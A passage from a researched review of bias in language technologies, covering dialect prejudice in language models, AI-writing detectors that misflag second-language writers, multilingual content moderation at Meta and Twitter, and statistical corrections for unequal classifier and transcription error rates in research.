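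Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 2,019 matched pairs of texts in African American English and Standard American English, and with unmatched tweets in both dialects. GPT-2 and two other older models associated African American English most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked explicitly about African Americans, but associated the dialect only with negative ones.

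The models also linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had been found guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show a tendency in the models but can't be used to predict the effect on real trials.

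Larger models understood African American English better but had stronger negative associations with it. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies, made associations with African Americans more favourable when race was named but did not significantly change associations with the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to a possible reason. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during this training, often score African American English lower than other text and are on average 4% less accurate on it.

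However, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the matched pairs differ in formality as well as dialect. Online workers wrote the standard versions, following instructions to fix punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. One worker changed "ppl" to "people" and "that's" to "that is", neither of which has much to do with African American English. Workers also removed swear words they had been told to keep. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original tweet than in its translation over 10% of the time. A model might judge the writer of the ruder, sloppier version more harshly in any dialect.

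Harvey and colleagues suggest real tweets in other varieties as a better comparison. Hofmann and colleagues' unmatched tweets were of this kind and gave similar results overall, but the two groups of tweets also differed in subject. The most convincing evidence comes from tests of single features. Habitual "be", "finna" and dropped "is" each produced negative stereotypes on their own. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random noise didn't produce the same pattern, which suggests that the models weren't just reacting to non-standard writing. Formality and swearing may well have exaggerated the effect but probably didn't cause it.

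### Newer models and a shopping assistant

The bias persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three rated standard English more favourably on nearly every trait. Most differences were small or moderate. The difference for articulateness was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, while ratings for determination hardly differed.

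When the models rated both versions of a tweet side by side, the gaps generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Training Llama 3.1 further to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

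These were the same 2,019 flawed pairs. Tidying a tweet's spelling and punctuation could easily make it seem more articulate and sophisticated, so the size of those gaps is little evidence of the effect of dialect alone. The growth in side-by-side ratings is better evidence because both conditions used the same pairs. All three models were released in 2024, and larger, more recent models might behave differently.

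*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the matched-guise test to housing and to two Nigerian varieties. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than with standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin did worst overall. The stereotypes differed for each variety.

A model that associates a dialect with negative adjectives does not necessarily give worse answers to customers who write in it, so Harvey and colleagues propose testing complete chatbots on the tasks people use them for. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, submits them and compares the quality of the answers. The auditor needs only an ordinary account.

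Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 versions of typical customer questions in standard American English and five other varieties, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus correctly gave the care instructions. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets. Its answers were worse overall for the other varieties, and typing errors widened the gap.

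Software produced the rewritten questions by applying grammatical rules, and real customers might not write that way. Native speakers had checked the software's output for every variety except Singaporean English, but they checked only whether it was grammatical. Still, all the questions went through the same changes in capitals, punctuation and typing, so formality is a less likely explanation here than in the matched-guise tests.

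### Second-language essays and AI detectors

Research on false accusations of AI use usually starts from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues. In March 2023 they ran two sets of human-written essays through seven widely used detectors. One set was 91 practice or test essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum and written no later than 2020. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13.

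On average, the detectors marked 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American essays. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89.

Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, since language models tend to choose probable words. They measure this with perplexity, the same quantity that Koenecke and colleagues used to compare the wording of Black and white speakers. For a passage of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

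perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the words in "plays an important role" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The phrase's perplexity is 2.8. If the words in "plays an outsized part" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, that phrase's perplexity is 11.9. A detector that flags anything below 5 would flag only the first phrase. Someone writing in a second language has fewer words to choose from and may rely on phrases learned for an exam, so their whole essay can be as predictable as the first phrase.

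To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays' vocabulary, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Because ChatGPT had edited both sets, calling them AI-generated was no longer simply wrong. But its edits lowered one rate and raised the other, which is strong evidence that the detectors were responding to vocabulary.

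Detectors that mistake second-language English for machine writing put honest students in an absurd position, since using AI could protect them from being accused of using it. Students who do cheat can also evade detection easily. ChatGPT wrote 31 college application essays, and the detection rate fell from 100% to 13% after it rewrote them in "literary language".

The size of the gap is less certain than the mechanism. The samples are small, the two groups differed in age and exam as well as first language, and all the TOEFL essays came from one website. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Russian, argues that the conditions in which a group usually writes may explain part of such gaps. If exam essays with a fixed structure look machine-made whoever writes them, a group that writes many of them will be wrongly flagged more often.

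### Why later tests disagree

Detector companies have since reported far better results on the same 91 essays.

The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives Pangram a false positive rate of 0% on the essays, which were kept out of its training data. It gives a rate of 7.7% for an October 2023 version of GPTZero, a rival detector, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. GPTZero now says that its version 5.0 also flags none of the 91 essays, and that the 2023 results shouldn't be applied to later detectors.

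A perfect score on 91 essays is limited evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of such essays would still flag none of the 91 about one time in 16. The essays have also been public since 2023, so a company can adjust its product until it passes. Pangram's results on two other collections are more useful. It wrongly flagged none of the essays in a collection by second-language school students and 0.09% of those in the other. At the 0.09% rate, it would wrongly flag 9 of every 10,000 human-written essays, compared with 770 at GPTZero's earlier rate of 7.7%.

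Turnitin, whose software many universities use, also found no significant bias against second-language writers in its own detector for texts that meet the detector's minimum length. Detectors have less to measure in short texts and misjudge them more often.

Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, reached a similar result with detectors they built themselves, finding no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. They trained the detectors on 10,000 GRE essays by test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, and Jiang, one of the researchers, reports accuracy close to 100%. Their detectors used perplexity too, alongside other features of the writing. So a detector can use perplexity without penalising second-language writers, at least if it was trained on many of their essays and judges only the same kind of writing.

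Tests of more detectors are less reassuring. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 systems on student essays and found that they labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often than other essays. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, found lower recall for English learners than for other students with all four of the open detectors they tested. The strongest, Desklib, had a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. Recall was also lower for tweets in African American English than for those in standard English. But the paper is inconsistent about whether recall refers to recognising human or machine writing, so these figures can't be converted into false positive rates.

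*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest test, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the company that did the editing. The table shows results for seven of the 13 detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have written much of them.

| Detector | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, edited |
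|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The choice of detector matters far more than the editing. Log-rank, which mainly measures how predictable the words are, flagged everything. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost nothing. Its low flag rate isn't enough to recommend it, because a detector that never flags anything would do equally well on human writing.

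Editors' corrections lowered the rate of false flags for MAGE but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which suggests that second-language phrasing is not always what makes a text look machine-written. The editors made fairly modest changes, whereas Liang and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for more native-sounding vocabulary throughout, which may explain why the effects differed so much between the two studies. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts originally written by native speakers, so their results show how often detectors wrongly flag second-language academics but not whether they wrongly flag native speakers less often.

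The findings therefore conflict mostly because they come from different detectors and tests. The 61% comes from early detectors, several of them built on GPT-2, and a small set of exam essays. The rates near zero come mainly from newer commercial products, measured by their makers, or from a detector trained for one exam. Many free detectors still perform poorly on human writing of any kind. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites Jabarian and Imas's audit of four detectors on 1,992 passages in six everyday genres. Open systems mistook up to 78% of the human passages for machine writing, and only one commercial product could still detect AI text when its false positive rate had to stay below 0.5%.

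A university that wants to use an AI-writing detector could test it on essays that its own second-language students wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, alongside essays by native speakers on the same courses. It would also need some AI-written essays, to check that the detector can identify them. The results would apply only to that version of the detector and that kind of essay.

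## Moderation of Arabic and other languages: wrong removals and missed hate

Most of the classifiers discussed so far were applied to English. Large platforms moderate many languages, and they can remove too much in one and too little in another. In May 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrongly removed posts in Arabic while missing harmful ones in Hebrew.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

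That month, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian posts and a rise in antisemitic ones. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination, and Meta commissioned one from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, looked at individual removals and had access to internal data.

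BSR's review, published in September 2022, found wrong removals and missed harm in both Arabic and Hebrew, but Arabic had more wrong removals per user, and harmful posts got through more often in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one for Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting.

Meta's rules also affected Palestinians more. The company bans praise of groups on US terrorist lists, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. A Palestinian who praised a decision by the local authorities could therefore break the rule. The penalties were steeper than those for hate speech.

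BSR suspected two further causes of the errors in Arabic. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect, and its classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects. The first problem could have worsened the second, because the classifier learned from reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes. BSR did not measure either cause but asked Meta to investigate both.

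At least one serious error came from a block list and had nothing to do with dialect. A contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa while updating the block list from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results.

BSR found no sign that Meta meant to harm either group, and described the effect as unintentional bias. It published no error rates, because the internal data wasn't good enough to release and nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. Wrong removals per user can also differ between groups even when accuracy doesn't. If Palestinians posted five times as much about the fighting as Israelis did, a system that was equally accurate in both languages would still wrongly remove five times as many posts per Palestinian user. The missing Hebrew classifier is firmer evidence of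 unequal treatment because it doesn't depend on these counts.

### What Meta changed

In 2022 Meta promised to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and to consider six more. According to Lawfare, it rejected only a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media.

In its final update, from December 2025, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented. This count is generous because Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation, and four of the 16 were things it says it was already doing before the review.

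The main change for Arabic came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects a post's dialect and sends it to the reviewers most likely to understand it. This addresses one of the causes of error that BSR suspected. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but gives no figures.

Meta has dropped two proposals that would have made errors easier to see. It won't give users more specific explanations of penalties for now, and it won't track how much hate is aimed at particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Without such tracking in 2021, Meta couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the fighting.

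The update discusses only the recommendations that were still open in mid-2024. None of them concerned Hebrew classifiers, so the update doesn't show how well Meta now detects hostile speech in Hebrew.

### The word "shaheed"

Some wrong removals come from the rule itself. The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for soldiers who die for their country and for civilians killed in a war or disaster, and some parents give it as a name. Meta used to remove any post that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it always considered this praise (MediaNama, 2024).

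A reporter for an Arabic newspaper who calls a Hamas commander "the shaheed" in a report on his funeral may just be using the customary word for the dead man. A classifier that applied Meta's rule perfectly would still remove the report, so better software or a reviewer who knew the dialect wouldn't help. As with reclaimed slurs in English, the right decision depends on what the speaker means by the word.

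In February 2023, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on its rule about the word "shaheed". Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word* reports that Meta's attempts to revise the rule had stalled. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* cites Meta's estimate that the word probably leads to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The estimate shows how much the rule matters, but it isn't an error rate, since some of the removed posts did praise violence.

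On 26 March 2024 the Board concluded that the blanket ban was unnecessary and restricted free expression disproportionately. It recommended ending the ban, noting that people often use the word about dangerous individuals in news reports, academic discussion and human rights debates. Under this recommendation, Meta could still remove a post that broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* reports that, in early results, this narrower rule caught the most harmful posts without restricting too much speech.

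Digital rights groups such as Access Now welcomed the opinion. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online and had sent the Board its own analysis of posts, worries in *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* that more prohibited content will stay online. Some probably will, because the narrower rule leaves up both newspaper reports that use *shaheed* and tributes to bombers in which the word is the only sign of admiration.

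### Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Less is known about moderation in languages that attract less attention. Over 18 months, the Center for Democracy & Technology studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases.

All four are low-resource languages, though Tamil has more than 80 million speakers (Iyer, 2025). *Lost in Translation*, the source of that figure, also summarises the findings on Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. In both languages, inaccurate moderation had suppressed speech and lost platforms their users' trust.

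Moderation problems differ by language. Kiswahili varies from Kenya to the Democratic Republic of Congo, so a reviewer who knows one country's usage, or a model trained on it, may misjudge posts from another. Tamil speakers use forums run by Indian companies as well as Western platforms, so their posts fall under several sets of rules.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. Besides scarce data, the experts' accounts point to systemic problems in how companies build moderation tools. Interviews are good for finding causes, but they can't show how often moderation goes wrong or which language is worst affected.

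*LionGuard 2* (2025) gives some figures for Tamil. Native speakers wrote 391 test cases in three languages to challenge a new moderation tool, and the researchers ran other tools on the same cases. The table shows how often two commercial services made the right decision.

| Service | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 81% | 71% | 67% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 54% | 40% | 36% |

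Both services did worst in Tamil. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary posts. Accuracy also combines wrong flags with missed harm, so it doesn't show which is more common in Tamil.

### Opposite errors in the same dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) separate the two kinds of error in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect decided which comments were sexist. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models, AraBERT and MARBERT, which they had trained on part of the collection.

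GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and AraBERT 0.77 on macro-F1, the usual summary score, which here averages the F1 for sexist comments and the F1 for all others. The scores are similar, but the systems made different mistakes, which can be seen in the share of comments each labelled sexist.

| Annotators' view | GPT-5.6 Terra | AraBERT and MARBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three called the comment sexist | 18–23% | 12–14% |
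| All three called it sexist | 93% | 78–80% |

GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 7% of the clearest cases of sexism, while the smaller models missed 20% to 22%. But it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the comments that nobody considered sexist. Four language models built for Arabic flagged 27% to 52% of those comments.

GPT-5.6 Terra often misclassified religious advice as sexist. For example, it flagged an Egyptian comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice, which no annotator had labelled sexist. Of the 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both smaller models classified correctly, 35 gave advice about religion or modesty and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. The smaller models tended instead to miss sexist comments that prescribed roles for women or generalised about women in the middle of a longer story.

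Each panel of annotators had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on what counts as sexist. This is a reason to treat disputed comments with caution, but all three annotators had accepted 23 of the 35 pieces of religious advice. A platform with a stricter policy might still want to remove some of them, but in this test GPT-5.6 Terra had the same definition of sexism as the annotators.

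GPT-5.6 Terra did best in Moroccan Arabic, with a macro-F1 of 0.84, and worst in Egyptian, with 0.74. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, found that a different model, on a different task, did better in Egyptian than in Moroccan. They had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless chatbot requests in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, then trained a version of MARBERT to identify the harmful ones. It scored 0.96 in Egyptian and 0.85 in Moroccan, its lowest score. General language models given only 14 examples scored between 0.70 and 0.74 overall.

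Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that the Moroccan score was low because of the dialect's distinctive vocabulary and a shortage of training data. A shortage in their own collection can't explain this, since it has 2,393 Moroccan requests and only 984 Algerian ones, yet the Algerian score was 0.95. The Algerian and Palestinian scores may be inflated. In both dialects, every harmless request was about adult content and every harmful one was about something else, so a model could score well just by recognising the topic. It is too early to say which dialect is hardest to moderate.

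### Models that flag too much or too little

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 moderation models on chatbot requests in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Turkish and Korean. They extracted rules from AI regulations and used language models to write requests that broke or obeyed them. These are the results of five models on the simplest requests.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
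|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 94% | 27% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3, small version | 46% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3, large version | 34% | 3% |
| Omni-Moderation | 1% | 0% |

The small Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often, which is no better than guessing. Omni-Moderation hardly flagged anything, probably in part because its fixed categories don't cover many of the rules in the regulations. gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because it received the relevant rule with each request. The rates combine all the languages, so they can't show whether a model treats Arabic speakers worse than English speakers.

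It isn't clear which of these models, if any, the large platforms use on posts. Zhao and colleagues don't identify any platform that uses them. In its 2025 update, Meta confirmed that its dialect routing is in operation but didn't name the classifiers it now uses for Arabic. The tests therefore show how difficult the task is for publicly available tools, and their results shouldn't be quoted as error rates for Facebook or X.

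### Hate on Twitter in eight languages

Outsiders can still check what a platform leaves online. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000, and the researchers checked five months later which tweets had disappeared. Of the public hate detectors they tested on the sample, Perspective API's score for attacks on identity performed best in all eight languages.

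| Language | Hateful share of tweets | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Average precision of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| German | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |

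About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and their authors may have deleted some of the missing ones. The differences between languages in the third column are not statistically significant. The Portuguese figure, for example, comes from 3 tweets out of 32.

Average precision summarises a detector's precision across all possible thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score tends to be higher where hate is more common, which may partly explain why the detector did better in French than in English. It can't explain the result for Turkish, where hate was almost as common as in French but the detector was nearly useless. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but only by flagging far more harmless tweets.

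Within five months, Twitter had suspended 27% of the Arabic accounts in the sample, compared with 11% of the English ones and 2% of the Spanish ones. Yet it had suspended only 9 of the 75 Arabic accounts (12%) that had posted a hateful tweet. A high rate of enforcement in a language is therefore no evidence that a platform is dealing with hate. Many of the other suspended Arabic accounts were probably spam, so the 27% doesn't measure wrongful suspension.

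### One threshold for two languages

Suppose a platform uses one classifier on 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 100 posts in each are hateful. In language A, the classifier gives high scores to many harmless posts about religion and politics. In language B, it fails to detect many of the insults, so its scores are generally low.

| Threshold | A: hateful posts caught | A: harmless posts flagged | B: hateful posts caught | B: harmless posts flagged |
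|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 1,980 (20%) | 70 | 198 (2%) |
| 0.7 | 90 | 990 (10%) | 40 | 50 (0.5%) |
| 0.9 | 70 | 198 (2%) | 10 | 5 (0.05%) |

With a threshold of 0.7 for both languages, the platform wrongly flags 990 posts in A and misses 60 hateful ones in B. Campaigners who speak B might reasonably ask for a lower threshold, but most of the additional wrong flags would fall on speakers of A. Lowering it to 0.5 catches 35 more hateful posts, 30 of them in B, and wrongly flags another 1,138 harmless posts, 990 of them in A.

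Separate thresholds work better here. With 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the platform catches 70 hateful posts and wrongly flags 198 harmless ones in each language. Compared with the single threshold of 0.7, the total caught rises from 130 to 140 and wrong flags fall from 1,040 to 396. However, the platform now misses 30 hateful posts in A instead of 10.

The example is simple because the classifier separates hateful from harmless posts equally well in both languages, and only the scale of its scores differs. When a classifier separates them badly in one language, as Perspective API does in Turkish, the platform can reduce either wrong removals or missed hate, but it will still have many of at least one. Hebrew in 2021 was an extreme case because there was no classifier, and therefore no threshold to lower.

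### Using the scores to guide reviewers

A detector that is too inaccurate to remove posts by itself can still help people find hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a typical 10,000 tweets, 29 would be hateful, and about 15 of those would be in the top 320. Removing all 320 automatically would wrongly delete about 305 tweets, but a few reviewers could read them all in an hour or so.

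The researchers simulated this arrangement with the staff numbers that the company, by then called X, reported in 2023. The simulated reviewers read the tweets that combined a high hate score with the most early likes, replies and shares. Across the six languages with published staff numbers, this review prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hate. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. X would need at least ten times as many moderators in Arabic to match what about 1,000 could achieve in German.

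The simulation has three reviewers read each tweet and assumes they always decide correctly. That assumption is optimistic for Arabic, given BSR's concern about reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together. Arabic and Turkish raise the total because detectors work badly in them. Both languages also mostly fall outside the reach of British and EU regulators, whose fines are one of the few financial reasons a platform has to hire more moderators.

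## What the errors do to research on these groups, and how to correct for them

Researchers use the same classifiers and speech recognisers to compare groups, for instance to test whether hate speech is more common in one community's posts than in another's. If the error rates are the same in both groups, a real difference usually looks smaller than it is. If the error rates differ, the comparison can show a difference that doesn't exist.

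### A false difference and its correction

Suppose 5% of posts in each of two groups are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of those in each group. Its false positive rate is 2% in group A and 20% in group B. The table shows how it would classify 10,000 posts from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 500 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 190 | 1,900 |
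| All posts flagged | 640 | 2,350 |
| Measured share of hateful posts | 6.4% | 23.5% |

A researcher who simply counted flags would report that hate was nearly four times as common in group B. Collecting more posts would only make the wrong figures look more precise. Unequal error rates can also hide a real difference. If 10% of group A's posts were hateful and group B's false positive rate were 6.6%, the measured share would be 10.8% in both groups.

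The researcher can recover the true share if the error rates are known. Flags come from hateful posts, which the classifier flags at the rate of its recall, and from harmless posts, which it flags at the false positive rate:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

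The corrected rate is (0.064 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05 for group A and (0.235 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.05 for group B, so the correction removes the false gap between them.

The gap disappears only if each group's share is corrected with that group's own error rates. If the researcher applies the 2% false positive rate from a test set of group A's posts to both groups, group B's corrected share is (0.235 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or 24.4%, and the gap grows from 17 percentage points to 19. Using the average of the two false positive rates, 11%, gives 16% for group B and an impossible −6% for group A. Applying one pair of error rates to both groups divides the gap by a fixed number, which cannot reduce it to zero.

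The correction also needs precise error rates. If the researcher hand-checks 100 harmless posts from group B, the classifier might easily have flagged 16 or 24 of them instead of 20. The corrected share would then be 10% with 16 flagged, or slightly below zero with 24.

### Errors over a whole sentence

Small differences in word error rate become large ones over a sentence. If each word has the same chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a 20-word sentence from a group with a 3% error rate has a 0.97²⁰ chance of containing no error, or 54%. For a group with a 10% error rate, the chance is 0.90²⁰, or 12%. So 46% of the first group's sentences contain at least one error, compared with 88% of the second group's. Real errors tend to cluster in noisy or rapid passages, so the actual share of error-free sentences is higher for both groups.

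Many of these errors do no harm, so suppose that only three of the 20 words determine whether a researcher counts the sentence as a complaint. The model gets all three right 91% of the time at the lower error rate and 73% at the higher one. If 20% of people in each group complain once, and any error in those words hides the complaint, the researcher will find complaints from 18% of the group with the lower error rate and 15% of the other group.

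A recogniser may also repeat the same errors with the same speaker. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, found that software could identify speakers from automatic transcripts at least as well as from human ones. They suggest that the errors may preserve features of a person's speech. If a recogniser mistranscribes somebody's pronunciation of "landlord" every time, a longer interview won't correct the error.

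### What readers think of the speaker

Transcription errors can also lower people's opinion of the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 American adults one-minute clips from talks by four South Asian men. They replaced each man's voice with an AI-generated one that had either an Indian or an American accent, while keeping his face, gestures and words the same. Each participant saw one clip with correct subtitles and another with subtitles from Google Meet, which had an average word error rate of 31%. Participants then rated the speaker's clarity and knowledge and the content of the talk on a scale from 1 to 5.

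| Rating | Accent | Correct subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 |

The errors lowered both ratings by about the same amount for each accent, but the experiment used the same faulty subtitles for both accents. In practice, ratings would fall more for speakers whose accents cause more recognition errors.

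The evidence is mixed. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues found that subtitle errors didn't affect opinions of the speaker, though it used different speakers for different accents. Kadoma and colleagues acknowledge that their American voices may not have sounded fully American, which could have hidden an effect of accent.

Their participants could at least hear the speaker. A research assistant who rates interviewees from transcripts alone is less likely to notice that the software is at fault. Playing the recording would solve this but also expose the rater to the accent, so correcting the transcripts first is safer.

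### Coding interviews and survey answers

Social scientists often "code" interviews, which means labelling passages by theme to count and compare them. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) tested whether language models could do this for 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. The interviewers had asked parents, in Rohingya or Bengali, about their hopes for their eldest child. Software had translated the transcripts into English, and trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews.

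ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 received a definition and four worked examples for each of 19 themes. ChatGPT did best, with an average F1 of 0.41, but small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes reached 0.54. The language models applied most themes too often, and the excess was much larger for some themes than for others. The sociologists coded secular hopes 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while in ChatGPT's coding the ratio was about 3.

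For many themes, the models' errors also varied with speakers' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex or education. The small classifiers' errors did so for only one theme in 19, about as many as chance would produce.

The errors changed the findings. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's codes showed no significant difference, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions if their eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes didn't support.

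The models are now old, and some of the errors may have come from the machine translation. Ashwin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2025 journal version, which lists Llama 3 among its keywords.

Models can also misclassify survey answers in a language with plenty of training text. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey panel. Experts had already sorted the answers into 22 categories. With one example per category, GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.71, well ahead of Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. All three did badly on "no reason" and "other", which were among the five most common categories, so their results distorted the picture of why people took part.

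Each model gave nearly the same answers when the researchers ran it twice, so consistency was not a sign of accuracy. Training GPT-4o further on 4,048 of the hand-coded answers raised its F1 to 0.87 on the remaining 1,024 and brought its category shares in line with the experts', but by then people had done most of the coding. The study had no English comparison, so it can't show whether the German language or the unusual categories caused the difficulty.

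Newer models are much better at this kind of work. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, April 2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 invented English transcripts in which residents of a refugee camp describe their unmet needs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human standard at an alpha of 0.92, compared with 0.94 between the two experienced human coders.

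Even so, some models with good overall scores regularly missed discrimination. Nineteen transcripts were mainly about discrimination, and 6 of the 14 models that the researchers examined closely got fewer than 80% of these right. One of the six, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an overall alpha of 0.88. The six models tended to code the service that the person had been denied instead. For example, if a clinic turned somebody away because of their ethnicity, such a model might record a need for medical treatment. An aid agency could then send more medicine to a clinic that would still turn the person away.

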